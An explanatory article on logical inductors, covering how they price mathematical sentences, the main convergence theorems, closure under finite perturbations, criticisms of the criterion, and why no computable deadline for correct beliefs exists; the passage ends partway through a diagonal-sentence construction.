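# How long logical inductors can be wrong about particular mathematical facts

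## What a logical inductor is and how it prices mathematical statements

A logical inductor is an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and revises them step by step as proofs of some of those statements arrive. Each probability is also the price of a bet on the statement. By definition, no betting strategy that can be computed quickly can win unlimited money from a logical inductor while risking only a limited amount. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen, Critch, Soares and Taylor, 2016) introduced the concept and proved that such algorithms exist.

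Most known properties of logical inductors describe their behavior in the long run. For example, the probability a logical inductor assigns to any provable statement gets arbitrarily close to 1, given enough steps. How many steps this takes for a particular statement depends on the details of the definition.

### Why probability theory cannot doubt a theorem

A person can be unsure what a computer will output for two reasons. They may not know the input, for example because it depends on a coin toss that nobody watched. Or they may know both the program and the input but not have worked out the result, as when the program prints the 87,653rd digit of π and nobody has calculated that far. The second kind of doubt is called logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about what follows from things one already knows. It can be resolved by thought alone, without any new observation, such as looking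 at a coin.

Ordinary probability theory can represent uncertainty about a coin toss but not about a digit of π you haven't calculated. One of its laws is that if A implies B, then Pr(A) ≤ Pr(B), because B holds in every case in which A holds. Let φ be the statement that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If φ is true, it is a theorem of arithmetic, and every statement implies a theorem, so 1+1=2 implies φ. Therefore Pr(1+1=2) ≤ Pr(φ), and anyone certain that 1+1=2 must be equally certain of φ. If φ is false, the same argument applied to its negation shows that Pr(φ) must be 0. The sensible probability for someone who has not calculated the digit is about one in ten, but the laws of probability rule it out. Garrabrant and colleagues trace this observation back at least to the statistician I. J. Good in 1950.

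Yuan (2016), in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, reaches the same conclusion by a different argument. An assignment of probabilities is coherent if it obeys the usual laws of probability across all the sentences of a formal language. By a theorem that Yuan credits to Haim Gaifman, the coherent assignments that give every axiom probability 1 are exactly those that come from a probability distribution over models, the mathematical structures in which the axioms hold. A theorem is true in every model, so it gets probability 1 from the start. Such assignments can therefore represent uncertainty about which structure the axioms describe, but not about a digit of π.

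Working mathematicians hold intermediate degrees of belief. Garrabrant and colleagues opened with the example of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the prime numbers. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic working with the company's AI model Claude, proved it in November 2026, and independent groups confirmed the proof a day later, as the Hindustan Times reported in *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*. Mathematicians had widely assumed for decades that it was true, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. They had evidence but were not certain. By the law above, anyone who accepted the axioms behind the proof should have been certain all along.

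One way to remove the contradiction is to require Pr(A) ≤ Pr(B) only after somebody has proved that A implies B. The philosopher Ian Hacking suggested something like this in 1967, and others have since. But this rule gives no guidance on what the probabilities should be before the proof is found, which is when they are needed.

Garrabrant and colleagues started instead from the betting argument that Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti used to defend the laws of probability. A Dutch book is a set of bets that are each fair by a person's own probabilities but together lose that person money whatever happens. Someone whose probabilities are coherent is safe from Dutch books, but this safety requires omniscience. If a reasoner gives a theorem a probability of 50%, a bookmaker who knows the proof can pay 50 cents for a bet that is certain to return a dollar. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore weakened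 the requirement in two ways. They considered only bookmakers whose strategies a computer can work out quickly, and the reasoner fails only if one of these bookmakers wins without limit while risking a limited sum.

### Proofs, prices and traders

The formal version gets its proved sentences from a deductive process D, a computable sequence of finite sets. The set D_n contains the sentences proved by day n, where a "day" is a step of the computation, and each set includes everything in the one before it. The proofs use the axioms of a theory Γ, such as Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for the whole numbers. In the usual example, D_n is the set of all theorems of PA with a proof at most n characters long. Every theorem eventually appears, but those without short proofs appear late.

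If we number the basic sentences of arithmetic, the deductive process gives the algorithm only a stream of reports such as "either number 92,305 or number 19,666 is true" and "number 8,517 is false". Any beliefs the algorithm forms about arithmetic must come from patterns in that stream.

The reasoner sets a price for a share in each sentence φ, which is worth $1 if φ is true and nothing if φ is false. The price P_n(φ), a fraction between 0 and 1, is what one share costs on day n, and it is also the reasoner's probability for φ on that day. If P_n(φ) = 0.75, anyone may buy the share from the reasoner, or sell it to the reasoner, for 75 cents. A market is a computable sequence of price lists, one for each day. Listing the prices explicitly separates what a reasoner knows from what it could find out. Most people know that 1+1 is even, but they have to count to find out whether a sum of seventeen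 or eighteen ones is even, and until they have counted, the answer is not among their beliefs. Garrabrant and colleagues compare the reasoner to a person who fills in one column of a large spreadsheet each day and can correct earlier guesses.

A trader is a strategy that buys and sells shares each day in response to the prices so far. Suppose "1+1=2" costs 90 cents, "1+1≠2" costs 5 cents, and a conjecture costs 98 cents. A trader that knows basic arithmetic and doubts the conjecture might buy four shares of "1+1=2", sell three of "1+1≠2" and sell one of the conjecture. It pays $3.60 and receives $1.13, for a net outlay of $2.47, then waits for proofs. A trader can also make money without any representation of what a statement is about. If φ and "not not φ" have different prices, it can buy the cheaper one, sell the more expensive one, and profit whether φ is true or false.

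Traders face two restrictions. The first is that they must be efficiently computable, which means that a computer can write down a trader's instructions for day n in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of n (polynomial time). Polynomial time is partly a convenient choice, and a stricter limit would give a reasoner that needs less computation but detects fewer patterns.

Traders must also respond continuously to prices, so that a tiny change in a price never causes a sudden jump in the size of an order. Without this requirement, there might be no acceptable prices. Logicians can construct a sentence χ that is true exactly when its own price on day n is below 50 cents. Consider a trader that buys χ at any price under 50 cents and sells it at 50 cents or more. This trader trades at every price and always profits, because χ is true whenever it buys and false whenever it sells. If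 its orders have to vary continuously, then there is a price between those at which it buys and those at which it sells where it does neither, and the reasoner can post that price.

### Exploitation and the criterion

The value of a trader's shares is uncertain until the relevant proofs arrive, so the definition considers every value the shares could still have. A world is an assignment of true or false to every sentence. A world is plausible on day n if it makes everything in D_n true and respects the elementary logic of "and", "or" and "not". These are the only requirements, so many plausible worlds are mathematically impossible. For example, until "1+1=2" is proved, there may well be plausible worlds in which 1+1 is not 2. Such worlds are ruled out as D grows.

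A trader's net worth in a plausible world is its cash, which may be negative, plus $1 for every share it has bought of a sentence true in that world, minus $1 for every such share it has sold. The trader exploits the market if its net worth, taken over all days n and all worlds plausible on day n, has a lower bound but no upper bound.

Garrabrant and colleagues use the example of a market in which "1+1=2" stays at 50 cents for ever. A trader buys one share a day. Suppose the proof arrives on, say, day 100.

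| Day | Total paid | Net worth, worst plausible world | Net worth, best plausible world |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.50 | −$0.50 | +$0.50 |
| 99 | $49.50 | −$49.50 | +$49.50 |
| 100 | $50.00 | +$50.00 | +$50.00 |
| 1,000 | $500.00 | +$500.00 | +$500.00 |

Up to day 99, there may be a plausible world in which the shares are worthless, so the trader risks 50 cents a day. From day 100 on, every share is worth $1 in every plausible world but still costs 50 cents, so the trader gains 50 cents a day. The trader exploits the market because its losses never exceed $49.50 and its winnings have no limit.

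If the price instead jumps to $1 after a million days, the trader makes half a million dollars and then gains nothing more. Its gains are bounded, so this trader has not exploited the market, however wrong the prices were in the meantime.

A trader can exploit the market even when none of the sentences it buys can be proved. Suppose PA proves "φ or ψ" but proves neither φ nor ψ. A trader buys ten shares of φ at 20 cents each and ten of ψ at 30 cents each, for $5 in all. Once "φ or ψ" appears in D, at least one of the two sentences is true in every plausible world, so the twenty shares are worth at least $10. The trader is at least $5 ahead, even though the deductive process will never show which sentence is true. If the market kept offering those prices, the trader could keep buying, and the market's losses would grow without limit.

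Under the logical induction criterion, a market is a logical inductor over a deductive process D if and only if no efficiently computable trader exploits it relative to D.

For every deductive process there is a computable market that meets this criterion. The proof constructs one, LIA, which each day searches for prices at which a weighted mixture of traders has almost nothing to gain. "Logical inductors are not intended for practical use", Garrabrant and colleagues write. They compare the theory to Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction, which no computer can carry out exactly but which has still been useful as a standard. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017), a shorter account of the same work, adds that how LIA changes its probabilities is not very transparent. The theorems below hold for any market that satisfies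 the criterion, whatever algorithm produces it.

### Prices settle, and settle coherently

The most basic guarantee is that, as n grows, the prices P_n(φ) of every sentence φ converge to a limit P_∞(φ), called the limit belief.

The proof that prices converge is typical of arguments in this area. Suppose the price of φ never settles. Then for some numbers p and ε > 0, the price drops below p − ε on infinitely many days and rises above p + ε on infinitely many others. A trader programmed with p and ε can react to these swings without predicting them, buying a share each time the price is low and selling it each time the price is high, and it makes at least 2ε per round trip.

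Two details need attention before this is a legitimate trader. Its orders must be continuous, so in place of a sudden decision to buy, the size of the order grows gradually from zero at p − ε/2 to its full amount at p − ε, and selling works the same way on the other side. The trader also has to watch how much it owns. A careless version might buy ten shares and sell them, then buy a hundred and sell them, then a thousand, and at each stage the possible loss would outrun all the profit so far. Its net worth would have no lower bound, and by definition it would not be exploiting anything. So the trader keeps its holding between zero and one share at all times. A short calculation then shows that its cash on day n is at least

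−p + (ε/2) × (total number of shares traded up to day n).

The holding swings between zero and one infinitely often, so the total traded and the cash both grow without bound. That contradicts the criterion, so the price must settle. This proves that a limit exists but doesn't show when the price gets near it. Nobody computes p or ε, whose existence follows only from the false assumption that the price never settles.

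Limit coherence describes where the prices end up. The limit beliefs obey the laws of probability together with the axioms of Γ. Gaifman showed in 1964 that three conditions are enough for this:

- if Γ proves φ, then P_∞(φ) = 1;
- if Γ refutes φ, then P_∞(φ) = 0;
- if Γ proves that φ and ψ are not both true, then P_∞(φ or ψ) = P_∞(φ) + P_∞(ψ).

Each failure would let some trader profit steadily. Suppose Γ proves φ but the price of φ settles below 1 − ε. By some day s, φ has been proved and its price has settled. A trader that buys one share a day from then on gains at least ε on each, for a total of at least ε(n − s) by day n. For the condition on sums, suppose φ and ψ are mutually exclusive, but φ settles at 30 cents, ψ at 40 cents and "φ or ψ" at 60 cents. A trader can buy a share of "φ or ψ" for 60 cents and sell one share each of φ and ψ for a total of 70 cents. If neither sentence is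 true, all three shares are worthless. If one is true, the trader collects $1 on "φ or ψ" and owes $1 on the true sentence. The trader keeps 10 cents in every plausible world and can repeat the trade the next day.

So a logical inductor reaches the omniscience that probability theory requires, but only in the limit, where every theorem has probability 1 and sentences that Γ neither proves nor refutes have probabilities strictly between 0 and 1. On any finite day, its prices may be far from coherent.

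Giving every theorem probability 1 in the limit is easier than it sounds. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that a trivial procedure can do it by pricing every sentence at $0, searching through all proofs, and raising a sentence's price to $1 when it finds a proof. But the procedure is no use for judging a theorem before then. Full coherence in the limit wasn't new either, since an algorithm that Abram Demski published in 2012 already had it. A logical inductor is useful only if it prices sentences accurately before their proofs are found.

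### How prices run ahead of proofs

The guarantee that prices will be early concerns lists of sentences. A list φ_1, φ_2, φ_3, … is efficiently computable if a computer can write down its nth member in time polynomial in n. The definition doesn't limit how long it takes to prove the sentences. The first might be proved on day 1, the second on day 10 and the third on day 100, and the gaps can grow arbitrarily fast.

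Provability induction is the theorem that if every sentence on such a list is provable, then

P_n(φ_n) → 1 as n → ∞.

If every sentence on the list is refutable, then P_n(φ_n), the price of the nth sentence on the nth day, tends to 0. That day may come long before the deductive process refutes the sentence.

Suppose the theorem failed, so that for some ε the price of φ_n on day n was below 1 − ε infinitely often. A trader could buy a share on one such day, wait until the deductive process had proved that sentence, and then repeat this on the next such day. Each purchase eventually earns at least ε, so the trader's profits grow without limit. It never risks more than about $1, because it holds at most one unsettled share at a time. Checking whether a sentence has been proved yet can be slow, and the trader has to be fast, so it runs the check for only a limited number of steps each day and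 treats the share as unsettled until the check finishes.

The trader in this proof may make money extremely slowly, since it might wait a billion days between purchases. The proof still works, because exploitation depends on whether the trader's winnings have an upper limit, not on how quickly they accumulate. Garrabrant and colleagues note that they chose their traders to make the proofs easy and that cleverer ones would profit sooner.

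Checking the nth sentence on the nth day is an arbitrary choice that matters little. The even-numbered sentences of an efficiently computable list also form an efficiently computable list, as do the odd-numbered ones, so the theorem applies to each half and therefore covers two new sentences a day. The same argument gives three a day, or n² by day n. High prices also last, since by a companion theorem, persistence of knowledge, the lowest price of φ_n from day n onward tends to 1 as n grows.

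Garrabrant and colleagues illustrate this with a program, prg, that takes a whole number as input and always outputs 0, 1 or 2. The program takes longer to run as the input grows, and Γ contains no proof that the output is always one of those three numbers. Each case is provable, though, by running the program on that input. The nth sentence on their list is "prg(n) is 0, 1 or 2". Writing it out takes almost no time, because that doesn't require running the program. So the list is efficiently computable, every sentence on it is a theorem, and provability induction applies.

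Suppose the deductive process needs until day 2ⁿ to run the program on input n. The proof of the 30th sentence then arrives on day 1,073,741,824. If the prices reflect the pattern by day 30, that sentence's price is nearly $1 that day, more than a billion days before its proof, and the lead grows for later sentences. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematicians Srinivasa Ramanujan and G. H. Hardy. Ramanujan produced formulas without proofs, and after Hardy had verified enough of them, he had good reason to trust the next one, even when its proof was far beyond him.

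The prices reflect only the pattern on the list. Provability induction doesn't help determine which of the three numbers prg(30) is. Using it for that would require a quick way to list the correct outputs, and there may be none for a program like this.

The example also depends on the condition "if the prices have picked up the pattern by day 30". Garrabrant and colleagues say that a market assigns the right probabilities to a list in a timely manner when, for every margin ε, there is some day N after which the price of the nth sentence on day n is always within ε of its correct value. They add that the definition doesn't limit how large N may be. For the program above, N could be 5 or far more than a billion. If it were that large, provability induction would still be true, but the price of the 30th sentence could be wrong on the day its proof came in.

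## What counts as an error, and what the definition leaves open

To say how long a price stays wrong, we need a measure of how wrong it is on a given day. Let v(φ) be 1 if the sentence φ is true and 0 if it is false. The error on φ at day n is the distance between its price and its truth value:

|P_n(φ) − v(φ)|.

A price of 75 cents for φ on a given day is an error of 0.25 if φ is true and 0.75 if φ is false. Whether the error reflects badly on the reasoner depends on what the deductive process has shown by that day and what it could ever show.

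### Four kinds of error

Suppose Γ proves φ and the proof arrives on day 1,000. Until then, the reasoner can rely only on patterns in other sentences, so some error is normal. The price of a theorem converges to 1, so the error must converge to 0, but the definition doesn't require it to be small by day 999 or to shrink steadily. The price could reach 0.90 on day 400 and be back at 0.20 on day 900.

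From day 1,000 on, φ is true in every plausible world and the reasoner could look up the answer, so an error is an oversight. The criterion still allows such an error for a while, as in the earlier example where "1+1=2" stays at 50 cents for a million days.

An independent sentence is one that Γ neither proves nor refutes. An independent sentence about the whole numbers is still true or false, but the deductive process never outputs the sentence or its negation. The inductor's belief in it converges to a value strictly between 0 and 1, so some error lasts forever. If the sentence is true and the belief converges to 0.7, the error converges to 0.3.

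We can also judge a run of sentences by frequency, comparing their average price with the share that are true. Suppose a reasoner prices 1,000 sentences at 10 cents each and 100 of them turn out to be true. Judged individually, the error is 0.9 on each of those 100 and 0.1 on each of the other 900, which averages 0.18. The error by frequency is zero, because the average price and the share of true sentences are both 0.1. If 300 had been true, the error by frequency would have been 0.2.

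### Why a wrong price can be a reasonable one

If the sentence "the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7" is false, a reasoner that assigns it a probability of 0.1 has an error of 0.1. A reasoner that has not calculated the digit has still reasoned well, because exactly one of the ten possible digits is correct and it has no reason to favor any of them.

Exactly one of the ten sentences "the digit is 0", "the digit is 1" and so on is true. If each costs 10 cents, the errors add up to 9 × 0.1 + 0.9 = 1.8. If each costs nothing, nine prices are exactly right and one is off by 1, for a total of only 1. By this measure the reasoner that charges nothing does better. But a trader can take one share of each sentence from it for free and collect $1 whatever the digit is. At 10 cents each, the ten shares cost the same dollar that they pay out, and the trader gains nothing. (Squaring the errors before adding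 them puts the two reasoners in the sensible order, with 0.9 for the 10-cent prices and 1 for the zeros.)

Garrabrant and colleagues treat about 10% as the right probability for any particular value of a late digit of π that no quick method can predict. They would distrust a reasoner that was almost sure, for no reason, that the 10^100th digit was a 9. An error is a fault of reasoning only if some quick strategy could have profited by betting against it. For most digits of π, probably no such strategy exists, and the only way to remove the error is to calculate the digit.

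### What "in a timely manner" promises

A market prices a list of sentences in a timely manner if, for every margin ε, there is a day N after which the price of φ_n on day n is within ε of its correct value. The correct values can be any list of target prices p_1, p_2, … that is quick to compute, such as 10 cents for every sentence, and need not be 0 or 1.

"Timely" here means early relative to the day the proof of φ_n arrives, which may be long after day n. It doesn't mean that learning starts early. Suppose a market meets the definition for ε = 0.01 with N = 5, and somebody scrambles all its prices up to day 1,000,000. The scrambled market still meets the definition, now with N = 1,000,000. The same is true for a scramble of any finite length, with a suitable N.

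Two theorems describe what happens to prices once N has passed. Persistence of Knowledge, which the previous section gave only for lists of theorems, holds for any list of sentences φ_n whose limit beliefs approach a sequence p_n that is quick to compute. If P_∞(φ_n) − p_n tends to 0, then the largest distance between p_n and the price of φ_n, over day n and all later days, also tends to 0. For example, let φ_n be "a sum of n ones is even". The limit beliefs are the easily computed sequence 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on, so for large n the price of φ_n is close to the correct value by day n and stays close. If prices kept straying, a trader that computed p_n could buy in each dip and sell once the price recovered.

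Preemptive Learning covers patterns that are hard to compute. Let H_n be the highest price that φ_n has on day n or any later day. The theorem is

lim inf P_n(φ_n) = lim inf H_n,

where the lim inf of a sequence is the largest number that the sequence eventually stays above, give or take any small margin. A mirror-image version relates the lim sup of P_n(φ_n) to the lowest price from day n on. So if every sentence on the list will at some point cost at least 80 cents, then for large n the price of φ_n is already close to 80 cents or more on day n. Otherwise a trader could buy on day n whenever the price was well below 80 cents and sell when it got there.

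Garrabrant and colleagues illustrate this with digits of π at positions given by the Ackermann function, which grows so fast that Ack(3,3) is 61 but Ack(4,4) is far too large to write out. Let φ_n be the sentence "digit number Ack(n,n) of π is a 7". Each φ_n is decidable, so its price ends at $0 or $1, but no quick method is known for telling which, and Persistence of Knowledge doesn't apply. Suppose the reasoner will price each sentence at 10 cents for a long stretch after day n, before the calculation finishes. Then for every sentence, the highest later price is at least 10 cents and the lowest is at most 10 cents. By the two halves of the theorem, P_n(φ_n) must tend to 10 cents, so the reasoner reaches its later estimate by day n. This argument assumes that the reasoner will settle on 10 cents at some point, and justifying that takes a separate theorem about frequencies.

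Persistence of Knowledge and Preemptive Learning add nothing to what we already know about a single sentence. If we apply them to one provable sentence φ by using the list φ, φ, φ, …, Persistence of Knowledge reduces to the statement that the price of φ gets close to 1 and stays there, and Preemptive Learning reduces to the statement that the price converges. Putting φ on a list with other sentences, say in fifth place, doesn't help either, because a limit doesn't depend on any finite number of the list's members.

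### Any finite stretch of prices can be replaced

The Closure under Finite Perturbations theorem makes this freedom exact. If two markets have the same prices on all but finitely many days, then either both are logical inductors or neither is. Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of a logical inductor that remains one even after somebody sets all its prices on the 23rd day to 0.

The proof turns a trader that exploits one market into a trader that exploits the other. Suppose markets A and B differ only on days up to N, and trader T exploits B. A new trader, S, makes no trades in A through day N, then places the orders T would place in B. Those orders may depend on B's early prices, which aren't available in A, so S includes a table of those prices. In LIA, only finitely many sentences have a nonzero price on any day, so the table is finite and S remains fast.

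The holdings of S and T differ only by the trades T made up to day N. A share's price and payoff both lie between $0 and $1, so each share T bought or sold by then changes T's net worth by at most $1. If T traded 40 shares, the net worths of S and T never differ by more than $40 in any plausible world. T's net worth has a lower bound and no upper bound, so the same is true of S's, and S exploits A. Therefore, if no efficient trader exploits A, none exploits B. The same argument works with A and B swapped.

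If we set every LIA price to 0 up to and including day 10^100 and leave later prices unchanged, the market has an error of 1 on every theorem until the zeros end. This includes "1+1=2", whose proof arrived near the beginning. If each day took a billionth of a second to compute, the zeros would last for more than 10^83 years. A trader that takes one free share of "1+1=2" every day gains 10^100 dollars in that time. But that sum is finite, and the trader can make only a finite amount more from LIA's prices afterwards. The market is still a logical inductor, so every theorem about logical inductors is true of it. Provability induction, for instance, holds with values of N that are at least 10^100.

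We could have used any other computable prices instead of the zeros, such as $1 for "1+1=3". So for any sentence, any day and any fraction between 0 and 1, some logical inductor assigns that fraction as the sentence's price on that day. This means no theorem about all logical inductors can limit the error on a given sentence on a given day to anything less than 1. Each logical inductor eventually prices each theorem nearly correctly, but there is no day by which all logical inductors have done so for a given theorem.

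Garrabrant and colleagues note that logical inductors can break Cromwell's rule, a maxim of probability theory that forbids assigning probability 0 or 1 to anything except a logical truth or falsehood. A logical inductor may temporarily assign probability 1 to the false claim that Euclid's fifth postulate follows from the first four, but it always corrects such mistakes.

### Any single sentence can also be right from the start

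The same theorem also shows that for any decidable sentence φ and any positive margin, say 0.01, some logical inductor has an error on φ below that margin on every day. In LIA, there is some day M after which the error on φ stays below 0.01. Replacing the price of φ on days 1 to M with its true value, 0 or 1, changes only finitely many days, so the result is still a logical inductor. Its error on φ is 0 through day M and below 0.01 afterward. One of the two possible replacements is correct, so such an inductor exists even if we don't know whether φ is true.

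This extends to any efficiently computable list of theorems. By Persistence of Knowledge, for all but finitely many n, the price of the nth sentence stays above 99 cents from day n onward. Each exception eventually stays above 99 cents too, and we can set the exceptions' prices to $1 until the last of them does. For the program in the previous section that always outputs 0, 1 or 2, some logical inductor has therefore learned the pattern on day 1, while another takes until day 10^100.

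How late a logical inductor is on one particular theorem depends on the inductor, and can range from no time at all to arbitrarily long. Lateness is therefore meaningful only for a particular inductor and a class of sentences. The class must also be rich enough that nobody could build all the answers into the inductor beforehand, as is true of the class of all decidable sentences of arithmetic.

### The objection that the results are only asymptotic

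A result is asymptotic if it describes what happens as n grows without limit. Garrabrant and colleagues list as one drawback of their algorithm that its properties hold either in the limit or asymptotically "with poor convergence bounds". On the Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum, the commenter IAFF User 240 argued that the weakness is in the definition itself. Exploitation depends only on whether a trader's winnings are unlimited, so the definition does not take into account how soon the market corrects a mistake.

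The commenter's main complaint was that the guarantees hold for each trader separately. Prices conform to each pattern from some day on, but there may be no single day by which they conform to all of them. LIA adds traders gradually, so on any given day all but finitely many have had no influence on the prices.

No single N is large enough for every list. On day 1,000, LIA has nonzero prices for only finitely many sentences, so infinitely many theorems have a price of 0. Suppose a list has one of these theorems in the 1,000th place and "1+1=2" everywhere else. Every sentence on the list is provable and the list is quick to write out, yet LIA's error on day 1,000 is 1. The same construction works for any other day.

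IAFF User 240 compared this to two ways of finding where a curve crosses zero. Newton's method uses the slope of the curve to move closer and closer to the crossing. The other method tries all the fractions in an arbitrary order. Both eventually get as close as you like, but only Newton's method is useful, so a definition that counts both as successes doesn't capture what matters.

One answer is that asymptotic results are common in theoretical computer science. Complexity theory, for example, classifies algorithms by how their running time grows, regardless of how they perform on any finite set of inputs. On this view, the 2016 paper is an existence proof. Garrabrant and colleagues collected seventeen properties that earlier writers had wanted from a reasoner about mathematics, and showed that one computable algorithm has twelve of them. They designed it to have only two, computability and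 resistance to exploitation by efficient bookmakers, and the other ten followed. They acknowledge that efficiency is one of the properties it lacks.

No single deadline can cover every trader, either. Suppose a digit of π is far enough out that each possible value costs 10 cents. Some trader has the correct digit built into its program and can turn $1 into $10. There are always later digits that the reasoner hasn't calculated, so on any day some trader can still multiply its money by ten. Similarly, a Bayesian reasoner can't choose between two hypotheses before the first observation on which they disagree.

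The comparison with complexity theory is weaker than it looks, though. Asymptotic running times are useful because algorithms whose running time grows slowly are usually also fast on inputs of ordinary size. Nothing similar connects the logical induction criterion to good prices on early days, and no computable function gives the waiting time for each sentence. We also can't check the criterion from early prices. If we run LIA until day 10^100 and set all prices to 0 from then on, the result is not a logical inductor, but its prices match LIA's on every day anyone will see.

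Closure under Finite Perturbations therefore proves that the critic is right about the definition. Any limit on early errors has to come from the workings of a particular algorithm. This doesn't refute the existence proof, which doesn't depend on speed, or show that LIA itself is slow.

### Whether the criterion should be weaker, or universal

Others have objected that the criterion is too strong. *No Constant Distribution Can be a Logical Inductor*, a forum post by the user Diffractor, proves that no market whose prices stay the same every day can satisfy it. The limit beliefs P_∞ are one such set of prices. No computer can calculate them, so they don't meet the official definition of a market, but the proof shows that they would fail the criterion even if markets didn't have to be computable.

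The argument uses an infinite series of yes-or-no questions, each of which Γ leaves open whatever the answers to the earlier ones. There are 2^m possible sets of answers to the first m questions, and each set can be written as a sentence. Exactly one set is correct, so their prices add up to $1 and at least one costs no more than $1/2^m. A trader goes through all these sentences in order, each day selling what it holds and spending $1 on the next one. Because prices never change, it always gets its dollar back and never risks more than $1. But when it buys the cheapest set of answers to ten questions, its dollar buys at least 1,024 shares, and in a plausible world where those answers are correct it is at least $1,023 ahead. This gain grows without limit as the number of questions increases, so by definition the trader exploits the market.

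Prices that have no error on any decidable sentence fail the logical induction criterion, while a market that is wrong about every theorem for 10^100 days satisfies it. Diffractor concluded that the criterion seems to restrict "the dance of the traders as they approach the limit" more than the limit itself.

The trader's profits are odd too, because it never keeps any of them. The day after it is $1,023 ahead on paper, it sells the shares for the dollar it paid. The definition could instead count a trader as exploiting the market only if its net worth in some world grows towards infinity, so that brief peaks no longer count. But constant prices still appear to be exploitable under that definition. A trader could add one answer at a time, always choosing a cheap one, so that a share of the sentence combining the first n answers costs at most 1/2^n dollars. If it spends 1/2^n dollars on each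 of these sentences and never sells, it spends no more than $1 in total and owns at least one share of every sentence. In the world where all those answers are correct, its net worth grows towards infinity.

A more promising repair is to ignore gains that a trader makes only in worlds to which the prices assign less and less probability. Researchers call the result the weak logical induction criterion (WLIC), to distinguish it from the original (LIC). Some constant prices satisfy the WLIC. Weakening the criterion may still make little difference, because of a second proposed change. The LIC concerns one deductive process at a time, so somebody who knew in advance what that process would prove could tailor prices to it, whereas the theory is meant to describe learning. The universal criterion (ULIC) applies instead to a rule for setting prices, and requires the rule to satisfy the LIC for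 any deductive process it is given, as LIA does.

According to an unpublished result, mostly by Sam Eisenstat, the universal versions of the weak and original criteria are equivalent, possibly under some further technical conditions. If so, the only additional prices the weak criterion allows are those tailored to particular deductive processes.

Neither change limits early errors. The market that prices every sentence at 0 until day 10^100 satisfies the original criterion, so it also satisfies the weak criterion. A rule that sets every price to 0 until day 10^100 and then runs LIA on whatever deductive process it is given satisfies the universal criterion.

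## Why no computable deadline for correct beliefs exists

For any particular logical inductor, such as LIA with all its details filled in, and for each theorem φ and margin ε, there is a day after which the inductor's price for φ stays above 1 − ε. How late that day is depends on the inductor. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that, for every logical inductor, no computer program can give each sentence and margin a day that is late enough whenever the sentence is a theorem.

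### Two searches that would decide provability

The result applies when the theory Γ can represent computable functions. This means that whenever a program outputs 12 on input 7, say, Γ proves that it does. PA is such a theory. Suppose a function f takes a sentence and a margin and returns a day, and for every theorem φ and every margin ε,

P_n(φ) > 1 − ε for all n > f(φ, ε).

The proposition is that the deadline function f cannot be computable. For a sentence that isn't a theorem, f must still return a day, but any day is allowed.

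Suppose a program did compute f. For any sentence φ, we could run two searches side by side:

- The first goes through all proofs from Γ and stops if it reaches a proof of φ.
- The second goes through all pairs of whole numbers b and n. It stops if n is later than f(φ, 1/b) but P_n(φ) is still 1 − 1/b or less, so that the price is too low after the deadline has passed.

If φ is a theorem, the first search stops and the second never does, because theorems meet their deadlines. If φ is not a theorem, the first search never stops, but the second does, because a logical inductor's price for an unprovable sentence has a limit below 1. Suppose the limit is 0.97. For b = 50, the second search looks for a price of 0.98 or less after day f(φ, 1/50), and it finds one because the price is below 0.98 from some day on.

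Exactly one search stops, and we learn from it whether φ is a theorem. No program can decide this for every sentence of a theory like PA. If PA proves only true statements, such a program would solve the halting problem, because we could apply it to the sentence "program M halts" for any program M. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can solve this problem. So no program computes f.

Garrabrant and colleagues expect a tradeoff between how much an inductor computes each day and how quickly its prices converge, and they leave it to others to quantify. LIA's running time isn't fully specified because it depends on the order in which the algorithm lists traders and fractions. The proposition holds for every such order, so extra computation per day may make prices converge sooner but cannot make the deadline computable.

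### One generous margin is already too much

The proof uses f at every margin, because the price of an unprovable sentence might converge to 0.9999. A similar argument shows that no program can even assign every sentence a day after which, if the sentence is a theorem, its price is always above 0.6.

Suppose a program g could compute, for every sentence φ, a day g(φ) after which φ always costs more than 60 cents if it is a theorem. Given a sentence φ, we could wait until both g(φ) and g(not φ) have passed, and then until either φ or "not φ" costs 60 cents or less. This must happen eventually, because the limits of the two prices add up to $1, so at least one limit is 50 cents or less. If φ costs 60 cents or less, it isn't a theorem, and we answer "no". Otherwise "not φ" does, so Γ doesn't refute φ, and we answer "yes". This procedure always gives an answer, and the answer is "yes" for every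 theorem and "no" for every sentence that Γ refutes.

Logicians have known since the 1950s that no program that always answers can say "yes" to every theorem of a consistent theory like PA and "no" to every refutable sentence. They call two such sets computably inseparable. *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability* (2026) points out that letting the program abstain on sentences that the theory leaves open doesn't help.

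### Most of the delay comes before the proof

Anyone who already has a proof can calculate a deadline. Suppose the deductive process checks one candidate proof a day, and let the nth sentence of a list be the theorem proved on day n, or "1+1=2" if that day's candidate fails. A computer can write out this list quickly, and every sentence on it is a theorem. By Persistence of Knowledge, each logical inductor over this process therefore keeps the price of the nth sentence above 99 cents from day n onward, for all but finitely many n. So, with finitely many exceptions, the deadline for a theorem is the day its proof is checked.

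This gives a program that returns a valid deadline for any theorem. It searches for a proof and returns the day the proof arrives, or some fixed later day that covers the exceptions. If the sentence has no proof, the program runs forever. No program can return a deadline for every sentence without first determining whether a proof exists.

The difficulty comes from the lengths of proofs, because no computable function of a theorem's length limits the length of its shortest proof. If one did, we could decide whether any given sentence was provable by checking every proof up to that limit, but no algorithm can decide this.

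The obstacle does not apply to some weaker theories. *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability* gives the example of Presburger arithmetic, which describes the whole numbers with addition but without multiplication. A program can decide whether a sentence φ is provable in this theory and search for a proof only if it is, so the program always returns an answer. For any fixed margin, a logical inductor over Presburger arithmetic therefore has a computable deadline, provided the deductive process works through candidate proofs as above.

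### A sentence that defeats a given deadline

The arguments so far prove that every computable deadline fails for some sentence, but they don't identify that sentence or show how large the error is. We can do both by constructing a self-referential sentence.

Let g be any computable rule that assigns a day to each sentence. The diagonal lemma, which Kurt Gödel's work on incompleteness made famous, provides a sentence χ for which Γ proves

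χ if and only if P_{g(χ)}(χ) < 1/2.

So χ is true exactly when its own price on its own deadline is below 50 cents.

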